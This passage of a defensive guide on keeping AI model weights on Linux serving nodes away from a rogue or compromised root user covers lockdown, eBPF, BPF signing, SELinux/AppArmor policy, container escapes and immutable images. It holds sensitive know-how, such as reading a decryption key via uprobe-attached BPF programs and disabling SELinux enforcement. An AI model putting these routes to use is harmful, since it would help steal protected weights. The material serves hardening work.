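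The fix limits the driver in ordinary guests to requests about one designated virtual machine. Xen also added a setting that removes the limit, and a new entry in the integrity group makes a locked-down kernel ignore that setting. The fix entered the standard kernel during development of Linux 7.0, and Zhao and Gross's *Xen privcmd driver* adapts it for openEuler's 5.10 kernel. Nodes that run Linux directly on the hardware were not affected. Operators who rent virtual machines on Xen need to confirm that their distributor has supplied the fix, since an unpatched node can report full lockdown and still be open to this bypass.

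### What confidentiality mode breaks

Integrity mode causes few problems on a server, but it blocks software that controls PCI devices directly, tools that tune performance by changing CPU registers, and unsigned drivers. Morris warned that such applications may stop working and advised testing before enabling the mode.

Confidentiality mode is much more disruptive than integrity mode. mjg59 explained in 2020 that the kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory hold secrets, so the mode blocks access to all of it. Engineers lose kprobes, tracefs and parts of perf, which they use to diagnose slow nodes and stalled network transfers. BPF programs can no longer read kernel memory. Some security monitoring agents use the same facilities to detect intruders, so the mode can make attacks harder to detect while it closes a route to the weights.

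Garrett advised general distributions to use integrity mode only, because the attacks that confidentiality mode prevents mostly concern special-purpose systems, whose owners can enable it themselves. A node that serves a valuable model is such a system, since it runs a small, fixed set of software and holds one secret that matters far more than being able to trace the kernel in place. The case for confidentiality mode is weaker on development and training nodes, where engineers diagnose kernel and network problems more often.

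He also described a compromise: because lockdown is a security module, another module such as SELinux could apply the same restrictions to most processes and exempt a few with verified signatures. He thought this was too complicated for a general distribution, but a company that maintains its own node image has more reason to try it.

When lockdown blocks an operation, the kernel logs the name of the process and the feature it tried to use, although recent versions limit how often these messages appear. On a serving node with fixed software and a tested configuration, nothing should normally trigger them, so an operator who sends the log to another machine can treat each message as a possible intrusion.

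## Can eBPF and kernel tracing tools read the weights?

With lockdown in confidentiality mode and ptrace_scope at 3, root can still read the serving program's memory through eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel without loading a module. Network software, profilers and intrusion detectors depend on eBPF. Lockdown blocks these programs from using the functions that copy kernel memory, but they can still copy the memory of the process they are tracing.

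### How a BPF program runs

A process passes a BPF program to the kernel through the bpf system call, as instructions for a simple virtual machine. The kernel's verifier then examines the paths the program could take and rejects it if it might access memory out of bounds or run for too long. According to Tux Machines' *LWN on Kernel, File Systems, and Trusted Publishing* (2026), the verifier checks a simple loop by evaluating each iteration until the loop ends, and sometimes rejects a harmless program because this evaluation reaches the instruction limit. Each run of a BPF program therefore does a limited amount of work. Programs store their results in maps, data structures that ordinary processes can also read.

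The eBPF verifier protects the kernel from faulty code, but it does not check whether a program should have access to the data it reads, so it can accept a tracing program that copies a decryption key.

An accepted program runs only when something triggers it. Tracing tools use three kinds of hook:

- A kprobe triggers the program when the CPU reaches a chosen instruction in the kernel.
- A uprobe does the same for an instruction in an ordinary program or library.
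- A tracepoint is a fixed hook that kernel developers have placed in the source, for example at the start of each system call. According to Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel* (2026), kprobes can do most of what tracepoints do, but tracepoints can run about twice as fast.

When a process reaches one of these hooks, the BPF program runs in that process's context, with its memory still mapped. A BPF program attached by uprobe to the library that decrypts the weight files can therefore access the serving program's memory.

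### Kernel memory and user memory

To copy data from an arbitrary address, a BPF program calls a helper, a function that the kernel provides for the purpose. There are separate helpers for kernel addresses and for the traced process's own addresses, and lockdown treats them differently:

| Helper | What it does | Integrity mode | Confidentiality mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| bpf_probe_read_kernel | copies from kernel addresses, including the direct map | allowed | refused |
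| bpf_probe_read (older) | copies from kernel or user addresses | allowed | refused |
| bpf_probe_read_user | copies from the traced process's memory | allowed | allowed |
| bpf_probe_write_user | overwrites the traced process's memory | refused | refused |

In integrity mode, root can therefore use BPF to read much the same memory that /proc/kcore exposes.

Kernel developers argued over these rules for years. Howells's (2019) patch, posted by Garrett, restricted both the write helper and the general read helper. Daniel Borkmann, a BPF maintainer, objected that the write helper cannot access kernel memory. The kernel now treats the write helper separately. Borkmann (2021), in *bpf*, noted that developers had added it only for experiments and that it could be abused, and he disabled it in integrity mode and above.

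Borkmann's *bpf, lockdown, audit* also changed when the kernel checks the read helpers. Originally, the kernel checked every call, and SELinux tested the permissions of whichever process had reached the hook, such as a web server unrelated to the tracing. On one Fedora machine, the resulting messages overwhelmed the audit system, which lost nearly 6.9 million records, and the machine ran out of memory. The kernel now checks once, when a process loads the program, and tests that process's permissions.

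An eBPF program that is already loaded keeps its helpers if the lockdown level rises later. If an operator enables confidentiality mode on a running node, a program loaded earlier can therefore still read kernel memory. Setting the mode at boot avoids this.

### A uprobe on a locked-down node

The eBPF helper that reads user memory has no lockdown check, and Howells's list of restricted operations includes kprobes but not uprobes. Root on a node in confidentiality mode should therefore be able to read the serving program's main memory from a uprobe, though this depends on how the uprobe is attached. Confidentiality mode closes tracefs, the file system through which some tools create uprobes, but only partly restricts the system call behind perf, which other tools use. Operators should test this on their own kernel. Blocking uprobes would not be enough to protect the memory, because an eBPF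 program on a system-call tracepoint can use the same helper.

These reads do not go through the ptrace check, so neither ptrace_scope at 3 nor a cleared dumpable flag prevents them.

While the example model is loading, up to 140 GB of plaintext may be within reach. Copying it at one 4 KB page per event would take about 34 million events, which would be slow and might noticeably delay start-up. The decryption key is a much easier target because it is typically 32 bytes long, and the serving program must hold it in memory if it decrypts the files itself. An attacker with the key can decrypt a copy of the stored files elsewhere.

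Like the ptrace interfaces, the user-memory helper cannot access HBM on servers with PCIe GPUs. Lockdown also blocks the write helper, so making the serving program fetch the weights from HBM is harder with eBPF than with ptrace.

Kernel developers are unlikely to treat any of this as a flaw. In 2026 they adopted a written threat model under which access to sensitive data through perf and similar interfaces depends on administrator permission, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*. Root normally has that permission, so closing this route is up to the operator.

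### perf and ftrace

perf records what the CPU is doing at intervals. A sample can include the interrupted process's registers and part of its stack, the area where a program keeps its working data. A thief might find a key in these fragments but would have great difficulty assembling a model from them. Confidentiality mode refuses only the uses of perf that its source code classes as unsafe, so the tool keeps working. A separate setting, perf_event_paranoid, limits users without the CAP_PERFMON capability, and root normally has it.

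ftrace is the kernel's built-in tracer, which records the kernel functions that run. Root controls it through tracefs. When Borkmann proposed a single lockdown check inside the kernel's basic copying functions, Garrett replied that not every caller needed one, and that as far as he could tell ftrace could not leak anything interesting that way. Confidentiality mode nevertheless closes tracefs, which also carries the kprobe and uprobe events that can record chosen pieces of memory. In integrity mode, root can use all of these.

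### Who may load BPF programs

Linux splits the relevant powers between two capabilities. CAP_BPF allows a process to load BPF programs and create maps, and CAP_PERFMON covers tracing and reading memory. Developers are still adjusting this split. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline update* (2026) lists a September change that requires CAP_PERFMON for additional kernel functions that read memory on behalf of BPF programs.

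CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes both powers, so a container that has it for GPU profiling may be able to trace the whole node. Withholding all three capabilities works well for containers but is rarely practical on the host, because ordinary administration, such as mounting disks, requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

The setting unprivileged_bpf_disabled blocks the bpf call for processes without these capabilities. A value of 1 holds until the next reboot, while an administrator can change a value of 2 back. The setting protects the kernel from other accounts but does not restrict root. In September 2026, developers fixed several verifier flaws that had let unsafe programs through. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) warned that unprivileged programs could use such flaws to crash the kernel or gain privileges.

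Operators can also block the bpf system call with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process can make. Docker's default filter blocks bpf in containers that lack the right capabilities. A container's filter does not apply to root on the host, so restricting host root requires a node-wide rule.

### Signed BPF programs

One such rule would accept only programs that the operator has signed. BPF programs are harder to sign than kernel modules because the loading software changes their instructions after the build. It fills in references to maps and adjusts the program to the running kernel's data layout, which would invalidate an earlier signature.

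Linux solves this with a loader, a small BPF program whose own instructions are the same on every kernel. Borkmann (2026), in *Documentation/bpf*, gives the signature as

Sig(I_loader || D_meta)

where I_loader is the loader's instructions, D_meta is a map that contains the real programs and their settings, and || joins the two. The process goes as follows:

1. The operator's build system signs the loader and the map together.
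2. On the node, the loading software freezes the map so that ordinary processes cannot change it, and ties it to the hash of this one loader.
3. The kernel verifies the signature over both parts.
4. The loader runs, adjusts the real programs to the kernel and loads them.

Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reported that Linux 6.18 included KP Singh's first version of BPF signing, in which the kernel checked only the loader and the loader then checked the hash of the real program. Developer Blaise Boscaccy wanted the kernel to finish all the checks before any security module made a decision. Paul Moore, who maintains the security-module framework, supported him because a module could otherwise log a success for a load that later failed. The BPF maintainers replied that a verified loader could be trusted to check the program.

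Boscaccy's alternative became a security module called Hornet, which Torvalds refused to merge in June 2026. In *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that he was not competent to choose between the two verification models and had to go by the maintainers' opinions, though he also found the BPF developers' arguments more persuasive. However, in the design Borkmann described the following month, the kernel verifies the loader and its data before security modules decide, which meets much of the original objection.

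A signature proves where a program came from, and the verifier and the capability checks still apply. The kernel accepts unsigned programs by default, as before. A security module has to enforce any signature requirement, and Borkmann noted that none of the kernel's built-in modules did so yet. Singh (2026) had proposed in May, in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, that one of them, IPE, enforce it. For now, an operator has to write the policy, usually as a BPF program that runs at the kernel's security checks.

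The choice of key also matters, because the process that loads a program can name its own keyring. Root could therefore create a key, sign a program and point the kernel to that key. In August 2026, Borkmann proposed a keyring reserved for BPF, which stays empty and sealed unless a boot parameter opens it for keys during start-up. With that parameter set, Borkmann's companion patch makes the kernel refuse keyrings supplied by the caller. Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki's *shirudo* lists the keyring among recent additions to the kernel. As with lockdown, this protection works only if root cannot change the boot parameters.

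### Why operators don't simply remove BPF

Monitoring agents such as Tetragon and Falco use BPF to watch programs start, files open and network connections begin. They often have to read file names and command lines from a process's own memory, so a ban on reading user memory would prevent much of their monitoring. Removing BPF would also affect containers, because on current distributions container runtimes use it to control which device files, including those for GPUs, each container may open.

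BPF can also block attacks on an unpatched kernel. Fastabend and colleagues report that Cloudflare takes four weeks to update and reboot its edge servers, whereas a BPF rule against the CopyFail kernel flaw in May 2026 covered the fleet in 26 to 30 hours.

The monitoring is less dependable once the attacker has root. Tux Machines' *LWN on Kernel* (2026) points out that Tetragon sends its reports through an ordinary process, which an attacker may be able to kill. Meta loads its programs at boot and pins them so that they keep running if that process dies, but this only partly solves the problem. Christian Brauner, who works on systemd's use of BPF, has asked for kernel changes to stop anyone from removing security programs or tampering with the data in their maps.

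An attacker who can load BPF programs can also use them against the defenders. A 2023 proposal, *bpf: security enhancement by limiting the offensive eBPF helpers*, singled out helpers that send signals to processes and helpers that override the results of kernel functions. An attacker can use the first to terminate a monitoring agent and the second to make some operations fail or appear to succeed when they did not.

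One developer argued in an early review of the lockdown patches, *bpf: Restrict kernel image access functions when the kernel is locked down*, that if root is untrusted, the only way to stop BPF from reading memory is to disable it entirely. That was reasonable before signing existed, but operators can now sign BPF programs, or load a fixed set at boot and refuse all others.

| Policy | Can root read the server through BPF? | Monitoring | Main cost |
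|---|---|---|---|
| BPF removed | no | only tools that work without BPF | container device rules and network software break |
| Fixed, signed set loaded at boot | only by misusing an approved program | approved agents keep working | every change needs building, review and signing |
| Any program root chooses | yes | any tool, but root can also disable it | relies on keeping attackers from becoming root |

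OpenAI and Cisco introduced Shirudo in November 2026. During start-up, it loads a BPF policy that controls every later bpf call, including root's. Bisi (2026) reports in *Shirudo* that the kernel then accepts programs only through signed loaders, and the node's TPM, a security chip, records each program that loads or unloads. Bisi had tried it only in an online lab.

In *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, Cruzado describes Shirudo as pre-release software that needs a patched kernel. Where Shirudo enforces its policy, Tetragon and Falco's BPF drivers cannot load their programs, and the networking software Cilium does not start. An operator who adopts it today would lose the usual monitoring agents until those agents ship with signed programs.

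Allowing only a fixed set of BPF programs works poorly for software that generates them while it runs, such as Cilium and the tracing tool bpftrace. The 2025 discussion of Singh's patches, *Signed BPF programs*, considered exempting certain trusted binaries or giving them a delegated key to sign what they generate. Either remedy reopens the BPF route to the weights if root can control the trusted binary. Exempting bpftrace would be especially risky because it runs whatever script its user supplies.

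A serving node runs the same few programs for weeks, so limiting it to a fixed set causes little disruption. The operator needs to review what each approved program can read, since root could copy the key with a signed tracer that accepts a memory address as a setting, just as with an unsigned one. This policy covers only the bpf call, so the node still needs confidentiality mode and ptrace_scope at 3.

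## Can a security policy confine the root user?

Even with lockdown, ptrace_scope at 3 and a fixed set of BPF programs, root can open a decrypted weight file, or edit the server's code and restart it. Mandatory access control (MAC) can block both, because its rules apply to a process whichever account it runs under. Whether a MAC policy restricts root in practice depends on the rules the operator sets for administrators. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, for example, leaves root almost unrestricted by default.

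### Where the kernel applies the rules

Ordinary Linux file permissions are discretionary. A file's owner decides who can read it, and root can bypass that decision with the CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE capability. Under mandatory access control (MAC), the operator's policy determines access, and neither the owner nor root can make an exception unless the policy allows them to change it.

*Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes the framework that SELinux, AppArmor, Yama and lockdown all use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) presented SELinux to kernel developers in 2001. In response, Torvalds outlined a general framework that could support any security model. The framework entered the standard kernel in December 2003. It adds calls to the security modules, known as hooks, at critical points in the kernel, and gives processes and files extra fields for the modules' data.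 Despite their name, the modules can't be loaded into a running kernel. The kernel's builder selects them, and a boot argument can override the choice, as *Linux Security Module Usage* in the Linux kernel documentation explains.

When a program opens a file, the checks run in this order:

1. The program makes the system call. If the process has a seccomp filter, the filter checks the call's number and arguments.
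2. The kernel follows the path and finds the file.
3. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions, which root usually passes.
4. The kernel calls its security hooks, and the active modules check the request in turn.
5. If no module refuses, the program receives a file descriptor, a handle that it uses for reading.

A module can refuse a request at step 4, but it cannot grant one that failed at step 3. The modules check the file that the kernel found, so a program cannot bypass the check by changing the path afterward.

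### SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock, BPF and seccomp compared

| Mechanism | Who sets the rules | What the rules refer to | Can it keep host root away from the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux | the operator, for the whole node | labels on processes and files | yes, if root's sessions run in a confined domain |
| AppArmor | the operator, for each program | mostly file paths | yes, if root's shell also has a profile |
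| Landlock | the program itself | directories, network ports, device requests | no |
| BPF security programs | anyone with the privilege to load them | whatever the program examines | yes, while root cannot remove them |
| seccomp | the program or its launcher | system-call numbers and arguments | no |

An SELinux label consists of a user, a role, a type and usually a level. Most rules concern the type, which for a process is also called its domain. A rule might allow one domain to read files of a certain type, and SELinux denies any access that no rule allows. A renamed file keeps its label, but a copy normally takes its label from the directory it is written to, so the policy must also control where a process that can read the weights may write.

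Most containers run in the same domain, container_t, and SELinux separates them by a pair of category numbers in the level field of their labels. According to ManKier's *container_selinux*, a process with categories c1 and c2 cannot write to files labeled c3 and c4. Containers in one Kubernetes pod normally share a pair, so the default labels do not separate a server from its logging sidecar.

AppArmor is the default on Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE. Its profiles list the paths a program can access, which makes them easier to read than SELinux policy. A process without a profile is unconfined, so a profile on the server alone does not stop an unconfined root shell from opening the weight files or attaching to the server. Profiles also have to restrict mounting, because otherwise a file may be reachable under a path the rules don't mention.

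With Landlock, by contrast, a program restricts its own access. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that any process can do this, that its children inherit the restrictions, and that nobody can lift them afterwards. A restricted process may attach only to processes in its own sandbox or in one nested inside it. A logging sidecar that restricts itself at start-up therefore cannot attach to the server, even if an attacker later takes over the sidecar. But restricting the server does not protect it from an unrestricted root process.

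Landlock does not change a serving program's rights to files and devices it opened before the restrictions took effect. Unless the program uses a flag added in version 8 of the interface, the restrictions cover only the calling thread and its descendants, so a server that already has many threads would be only partly restricted. Rules on one layer of an overlay file system, which most container images use, do not apply to the merged files visible inside the container.

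BPF programs can attach to the same kernel hooks. According to *LSM BPF Programs* in the Linux kernel documentation, a privileged user can write a node-wide policy as a BPF program and load it without a restart. Destroying the link between the program and its hook removes the policy just as easily. Wandke and Satterfield (2025), of the NSA, warn that any privileged process can manipulate all of a node's BPF objects, and that SELinux's coarse controls on BPF access make it hard to protect a particular program.

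Meta uses this method for AI work. *BpfJailer* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) describes a system that Meta built to confine untrusted code, which both AI training and prompt handling involve, and to stop insiders and attackers from tampering with user data. The system restricts network access, file access and communication between processes. According to Wisehart, it now covers privileged roles too. It starts on demand across most of Meta's infrastructure but always runs on the most important systems, in some cases from the first process onwards. The talk's agenda also includes the challenges of confining root.

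Seccomp is narrower than the others. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other measures. A filter can check a call's arguments but cannot follow pointers into memory. It can block ptrace and process_vm_readv completely, but reading /proc/PID/mem takes only the ordinary calls for opening and reading files. The file's path is passed as a pointer, so the filter cannot distinguish this file from a log file.

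### A policy for the example node

The example node runs eight workers that serve its 140 GB of weights, and a logging sidecar. Suppose the operator uses SELinux to define separate domains for the server, the sidecar, a GPU health monitor and people who log in. Administrators start in the login domain and stay there when they become root.

Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* shows that a security policy can confine the root user. A person's SELinux user cannot change after login. In one procedure, an administrator mapped to a confined user switches to root with sudo, and the session's label stays the same. But Red Hat's ready-made administrator role is too broad for this node because it includes managing the SELinux policy by default. Operators can separate policy management from other administration by disabling one policy module, but they also have to remove the role's access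 to the weights.

The table lists what an intruder with root might try from the login domain, and which rule stops it:

| Attempt | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| Open a decrypted weight file | Only the server domain may read files with the weights label |
| Read the disk underneath the file system | The login domain may not open disk devices |
| Attach to a worker, or use /proc/PID/mem or process_vm_readv | No other domain may ptrace the server |
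| Read the server's environment variables | No other domain may read the server's entries in /proc |
| Open a GPU | Only the server and the health monitor may open the GPU device files |
| Read /proc/kcore | The login domain may not open it |
| Read the server's memory with a BPF program | The login domain may not load BPF programs |
| Load a kernel module or a new policy | No domain may do so once the node has started |
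| Collect a GPU core dump | Any dump the server writes gets the weights label |
| Change the server's code or settings and restart it | The login domain may not write to the server's program files, configuration or service definition |

SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, so the policy author implements most of these rows by omitting a permission. A "neverallow" statement in the policy source makes the policy compiler reject any later rule that grants that permission.

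One ptrace rule covers all three interfaces in its row because they share a permission check. The environment variables need a separate rule because SELinux treats the weaker "read" level of that check as a different permission. ManKier also lists a switch that stops every process from debugging any other, which suits a node where nobody runs a debugger.

The last row is the easiest to forget. If an administrator can change a Python file that the server imports, the altered code runs in the server domain and can read everything the server can. The same applies to a library directory, a start-up script or an environment variable that names a plug-in. The operator has to include the server's main program and everything else that determines what runs in that domain.

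The GPU rule is less complete than the file rule. The health monitor needs to open the device files, and once it has, SELinux offers little control over which of the many requests the driver accepts the monitor can make. Denying these files to everything else still prevents the sidecar or a login session from using them to attack the driver.

SELinux has two switches that restrict module loading and policy changes, both off by default. According to AlmaLinux's list of policy switches, `secure_mode_insmod` prevents processes from moving into the domain that loads modules, and `secure_mode_policyload` prevents them from loading policy, leaving enforcing mode or changing any switch. If `secure_mode_insmod` is on from the start of boot, GPU and network drivers may fail to load. A workable order is to start the node, load the drivers, turn on the module switch and then the policy switch, and only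 after that let the server request its decryption key.

### How GPU software weakens the policy

A confined container often cannot use a GPU until someone adjusts the policy. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* notes that GPU containers on some Red Hat systems fail with "Insufficient Permissions" unless the operator starts them with `label=disable`. It warns that this option removes SELinux separation and runs the container in an unconfined type. In Fedora Discussion's *How to use Nvidia container-toolkit without disabling selinux?*, a user of Ollama, a program for running language models, reports being able to reach the GPU only with this option and asks for an alternative.

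NVIDIA's *Running Containers* describes a package for the company's DGX servers that defines a type, `nvidia_container_t`, for containers that use GPUs. A Red Hat guide gives instructions for installing a similar policy on other servers so that GPU containers need not run as privileged. Neither policy includes the example node's rules about weights. If every GPU container runs in that type, giving the type permission to read weight files gives it to all of them, and only the category numbers separate one container from another.

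vLLM's Docker instructions give workers enough shared memory either by increasing the container's private allowance or by sharing the host's shared memory. With the second option, Docker also turns off SELinux separation for the container. Operators can keep this separation by choosing the larger private allowance.

**Privileged containers** run outside the policy, because Docker starts them without its AppArmor profile and SELinux runs them in an unconfined domain. A monitoring agent started this way is unconfined even if every rule for the server is correct.

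Vendor packages can also loosen rules for the whole node. In *Security regression with respect to SELinux*, a bug report on Red Hat's sandboxed-containers product, Greg Kurz of Red Hat reported that installing Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, turns on a switch called `container_use_devices`. Kata needs access to only one device, the interface to AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines, but the switch gives every container on the host access to all host devices, including those that don't use Kata. On the example node, it would undo the rule on GPU device files for any container domain that the switch covers. Operators should compare a node's switches with the intended list after each installation.

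A strict policy can also block legitimate workloads. A Red Hat notice describes such a failure in OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product. Version 4.18.22 included a new version of the program that starts containers, which began using BPF to manage their access to devices. The SELinux policy did not fully account for this change, so some clusters could not run GPU workloads until operators changed that program or installed a fix.

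An engineer facing such an outage may switch the node to permissive mode, in which SELinux logs violations but allows them. This is useful for testing a new policy, but it removes SELinux's protection from the whole node. The engineer can instead make a single domain permissive, so that only that domain loses protection while someone repairs the rules.

### When root can change the policy

Red Hat maps every account, including root, to an unconfined SELinux user by default. An intruder with root on such a node can put SELinux in permissive mode with one command, unless the policy switch that blocks this is on. Services still run in their own domains, so the default policy contains a compromised web server or container, but it does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen administrator password.

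*SELinux boolean* (Szymczak, 2014) showed that root on Fedora 20 could not leave enforcing mode while the policy switch was on, but could turn the switch off and then leave. Fedora released a fix about five weeks later. Operators can check their own nodes by trying to turn the switch back off on a test machine.

A restart can still remove the protection. Szymczak noted that a boot argument can start SELinux in permissive mode, and root may also be able to install a different policy on disk. As with ptrace_scope set to 3, the key service therefore has to withhold the key from a node that started with altered settings. An attacker who has compromised the kernel doesn't need a restart, because SELinux's mode and labels are stored in kernel memory.

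### Container escapes as tests of SELinux and AppArmor

Red Hat (2025) recommends SELinux for all containers, because a process that escapes can reach no host files except container content. That holds only if the process carries the right label when it escapes. Three flaws in runc, the program that Docker and most Kubernetes installations use to start containers, tested this in November 2025. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, analysed how the default policies would fare against each:

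| Flaw | What it gave the attacker | Default AppArmor profile | Default SELinux policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | write access to protected kernel settings under /proc | blocks it | does not help |
| CVE-2025-52565 | the same, through the container's console device | does not help | should block it |
| CVE-2025-52881 | control over where runc's own writes go, including the write that sets the container's label | does not stop the full attack | does not stop the full attack |

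All three flaws could lead to a complete escape. Whether AppArmor or SELinux blocks the first two is almost accidental. For CVE-2025-31133, AppArmor's default profile blocks unexpected writes to the protected paths, but runc relabels the mount so that SELinux lets the container use it. For the console flaw, runc doesn't relabel the mount, so SELinux should refuse the write, but AppArmor's profile allows access to the console.

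The third flaw undermines both defences because an attacker can use it to start a container without its label and then exploit either of the other two. In the full attack, runc itself performs the harmful write, and a container runtime needs enough privilege to write almost anywhere under /proc. Sarai expects that SELinux's restrictions on runc would not prevent the escape. The runc developers had partly fixed a similar flaw in 2019 and knew a variant was possible, but someone reported one before they finished a more thorough fix.

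These ratings come from the developers' analysis of the code, not from published trials, but the developers know the program well and rate their own mitigations unfavourably. Running containers as an ordinary user, or in a user namespace that excludes the host's root account, stops attacks that use the first two flaws. Running runc itself without root blocks most of the writes that the third depends on. All three attacks require the attacker to influence how a container starts, for instance by supplying its image, so a serving node that runs only the operator's own images is much less exposed than a cluster that builds or runs customers' containers.

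### CrackArmor and flaws in the policy code

MAC modules are kernel code, so they can have exploitable flaws. In March 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed nine in AppArmor. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) reported that they dated back to kernel 4.11, from 2017, and counted more than 12.6 million enterprise Linux systems with AppArmor on by default. The flaws let an ordinary user load, replace or remove profiles, which only an administrator should be able to do. On a node that relies on AppArmor to hide the weight files, removing one profile would remove that protection.

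The central flaw was a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into acting for them. Any process could open AppArmor's control files, and the kernel checked only the permissions of whichever program wrote to them. According to Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026), on hosts that run no containers, the attack needs a cooperating privileged program, and the one that Qualys used works only from accounts that have a password. A service account without a password could not have used it.

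The other flaws corrupted or leaked kernel memory. Qualys used one of them to alter the page cache's copy of the password file and become root. Ubuntu warns that attackers who supply their own container images could exploit the kernel flaws without a cooperating program. It calls an escape from such a container theoretical, whereas Abbasi claims that the flaws break container isolation.

Abbasi argues that CrackArmor shows errors in one implementation and does not discredit MAC. The argument is fair for MAC as a model, and SELinux does not share the affected code. But operators depend on the implementation, and these errors let ordinary users gain powers they would not have had on a node without AppArmor. Abbasi also notes that AppArmor's service scripts can unload profiles during an upgrade or restart, leaving programs unconfined without alerting anyone.

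The fix requires a new kernel and a reboot. Ubuntu lists several of the kernels it builds for NVIDIA hardware as affected, and one had not yet received its update. For nodes that cannot reboot at once, Ubuntu released updates to the su and sudo programs as a partial remedy, and Abbasi recommends watching AppArmor's control directory for unexpected changes. Profiles on a serving node should change only with a new release, so any unexpected change is worth an immediate alert.

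## What does a read-only image without a shell prevent?

Mandatory access control can confine root, but root may be able to install a weaker policy on the disk and restart the node. An immutable operating system prevents this. The operator's build system produces the whole operating system as one signed image, the node mounts it read-only, and the kernel checks what it reads from the disk against known hashes.

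Such systems have no package manager. The stricter ones also leave out the SSH server, used for remote login, and the shell, which runs typed commands. Administrators change the software by replacing the image, and they adjust the few remaining settings through a narrow API.

Bottlerocket, an open-source operating system from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running containers, follows this design closely. AWS's *Security features of Bottlerocket, an open source Linux-based operating system* describes an image with no shells, interpreters or package manager, where any additional software runs in containers. Bottlerocket's *Concepts* describes a set of image variants, each with fixed drivers and tools for one processor architecture, platform and container scheduler. The operator therefore knows exactly what is on the host.

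### How dm-verity checks the disk

dm-verity is a kernel feature that makes a disk partition read-only and checks it block by block. It relies on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the data changes. Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes how the hashes form a tree, which the build system creates in advance:

1. It divides the partition into blocks, usually of 4 KB, and calculates a 32-byte hash of each.
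2. It packs these hashes into blocks of their own, 128 to a block, and hashes those blocks in turn.
3. It repeats this until a single block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash, and it depends on every byte of the partition.

A one-gibibyte partition has 262,144 data blocks. Their hashes fill 2,048 blocks, the hashes of those blocks fill 16 more, and the hashes of those 16 fit in one. The whole tree takes up about 8.5 MB, or 0.8 per cent of the partition's size.

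On the running node, the kernel checks data as programs ask for it:

1. If the data is already in the page cache, the kernel returns it without a check.
2. Otherwise, the kernel reads the block from disk, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash.
3. It verifies the stored hash against the level above, and so on up to the root hash.
4. If everything matches, the block enters the page cache. If anything differs, the read fails.

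An operator can make the kernel restart or panic on a mismatch, as Bottlerocket does. When AWS demonstrated this by overwriting part of the hash partition and clearing the page cache, the node rebooted immediately. Two other options weaken the protection. One logs the corruption but returns the data anyway. The other saves processing time by checking each data block only on its first read, so it misses changes an attacker makes to the block on disk after that read.

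dm-verity checks data as it is read from disk into the page cache, so it does not detect changes that an attacker later makes to the cached copy through a kernel flaw. It also does not hide a file's contents from any process with permission to read it.

### Where the root hash comes from

An attacker who can write to the whole disk could replace both the files and the hash tree, so the root hash has to come from a source they can't change. Cressey (2023), in *docs*, security notes for Bottlerocket, called dm-verity incomplete unless Secure Boot is on. Bottlerocket extends Secure Boot's signature checks to the bootloader's configuration file. According to Bottlerocket's *Chain of Trust*, this file contains the root hash, and the boot stops if any check fails.

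CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system from France's cybersecurity agency, puts the kernel, its initial start-up files and its command line in a single signed file, according to its *Boot chain and integrity guarantees*. The command line includes the root hash and can also set the lockdown mode and the list of security modules, so editing any of these values in the file breaks the signature.

The protection also depends on which signing keys the firmware trusts. Most servers come with a Microsoft key that the firmware uses to verify the bootloaders of many Linux distributions, so an intruder could install one of those instead of the operator's image. Microsoft has not signed Bottlerocket's bootloader, so operators of physical servers have to add Bottlerocket's certificate to the firmware. To exclude other distributions, they must also remove the Microsoft key, after checking that no graphics or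 network card needs it to start. Cressey advises setting a password on the firmware menu, because anyone who can open it can turn Secure Boot off.

An attacker might reinstall an old image that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature. The service that releases the weights' decryption key should therefore check the image's version as well as its signature.

### How administrators get in

Removing the shell from the image doesn't necessarily remove administrators' access. The main systems differ a great deal in this respect:

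| System | Administrator's way in | Source of the GPU driver |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlerocket | control container, optional admin container or privileged Kubernetes pod | built into the GPU variants |
| Talos Linux | API with client certificates, or privileged Kubernetes pod | signed extension added to the image |
| Flatcar Container Linux | SSH and an ordinary shell | compiled on the node at start-up, or a prebuilt extension |
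| Google's Container-Optimized OS | SSH and an ordinary shell | an installer that downloads prebuilt modules |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | none | part of Apple's signed image |

Bottlerocket's *Shell-less Host* describes two containers that give access from outside the host. The control container, on by default in the variants for AWS's own container services, can call the settings API. Administrators reach it through AWS Systems Manager, where the operator can restrict who connects and record every command. The admin container is off by default, but an administrator can start it from the control container and then open a full root shell on the host. The admin container's SELinux domain was permissive when AWS described it.

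According to a reply in the Bottlerocket forum thread *Admin Container available by default, but doc says disabled*, no standard setting makes the admin container impossible to start. The reply suggests building a custom control container as a workaround. Bottlerocket's *FAQ* gives a command that, even with both containers disabled, starts a privileged debugging pod on a chosen node, from which an administrator can run the host's own programs. A Kubernetes account that can create such pods is therefore equivalent to root. AWS recommends using an admission policy, a set of rules that Kubernetes applies before it starts a pod, to refuse privileged containers that don't need that power.

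AWS warns that write access to Bottlerocket's settings API gives full control of the configuration, including the ability to run a container from any source with privileges that bypass other restrictions. Bottlerocket's SELinux policy keeps ordinary containers from using the API, but privileged containers can use it.

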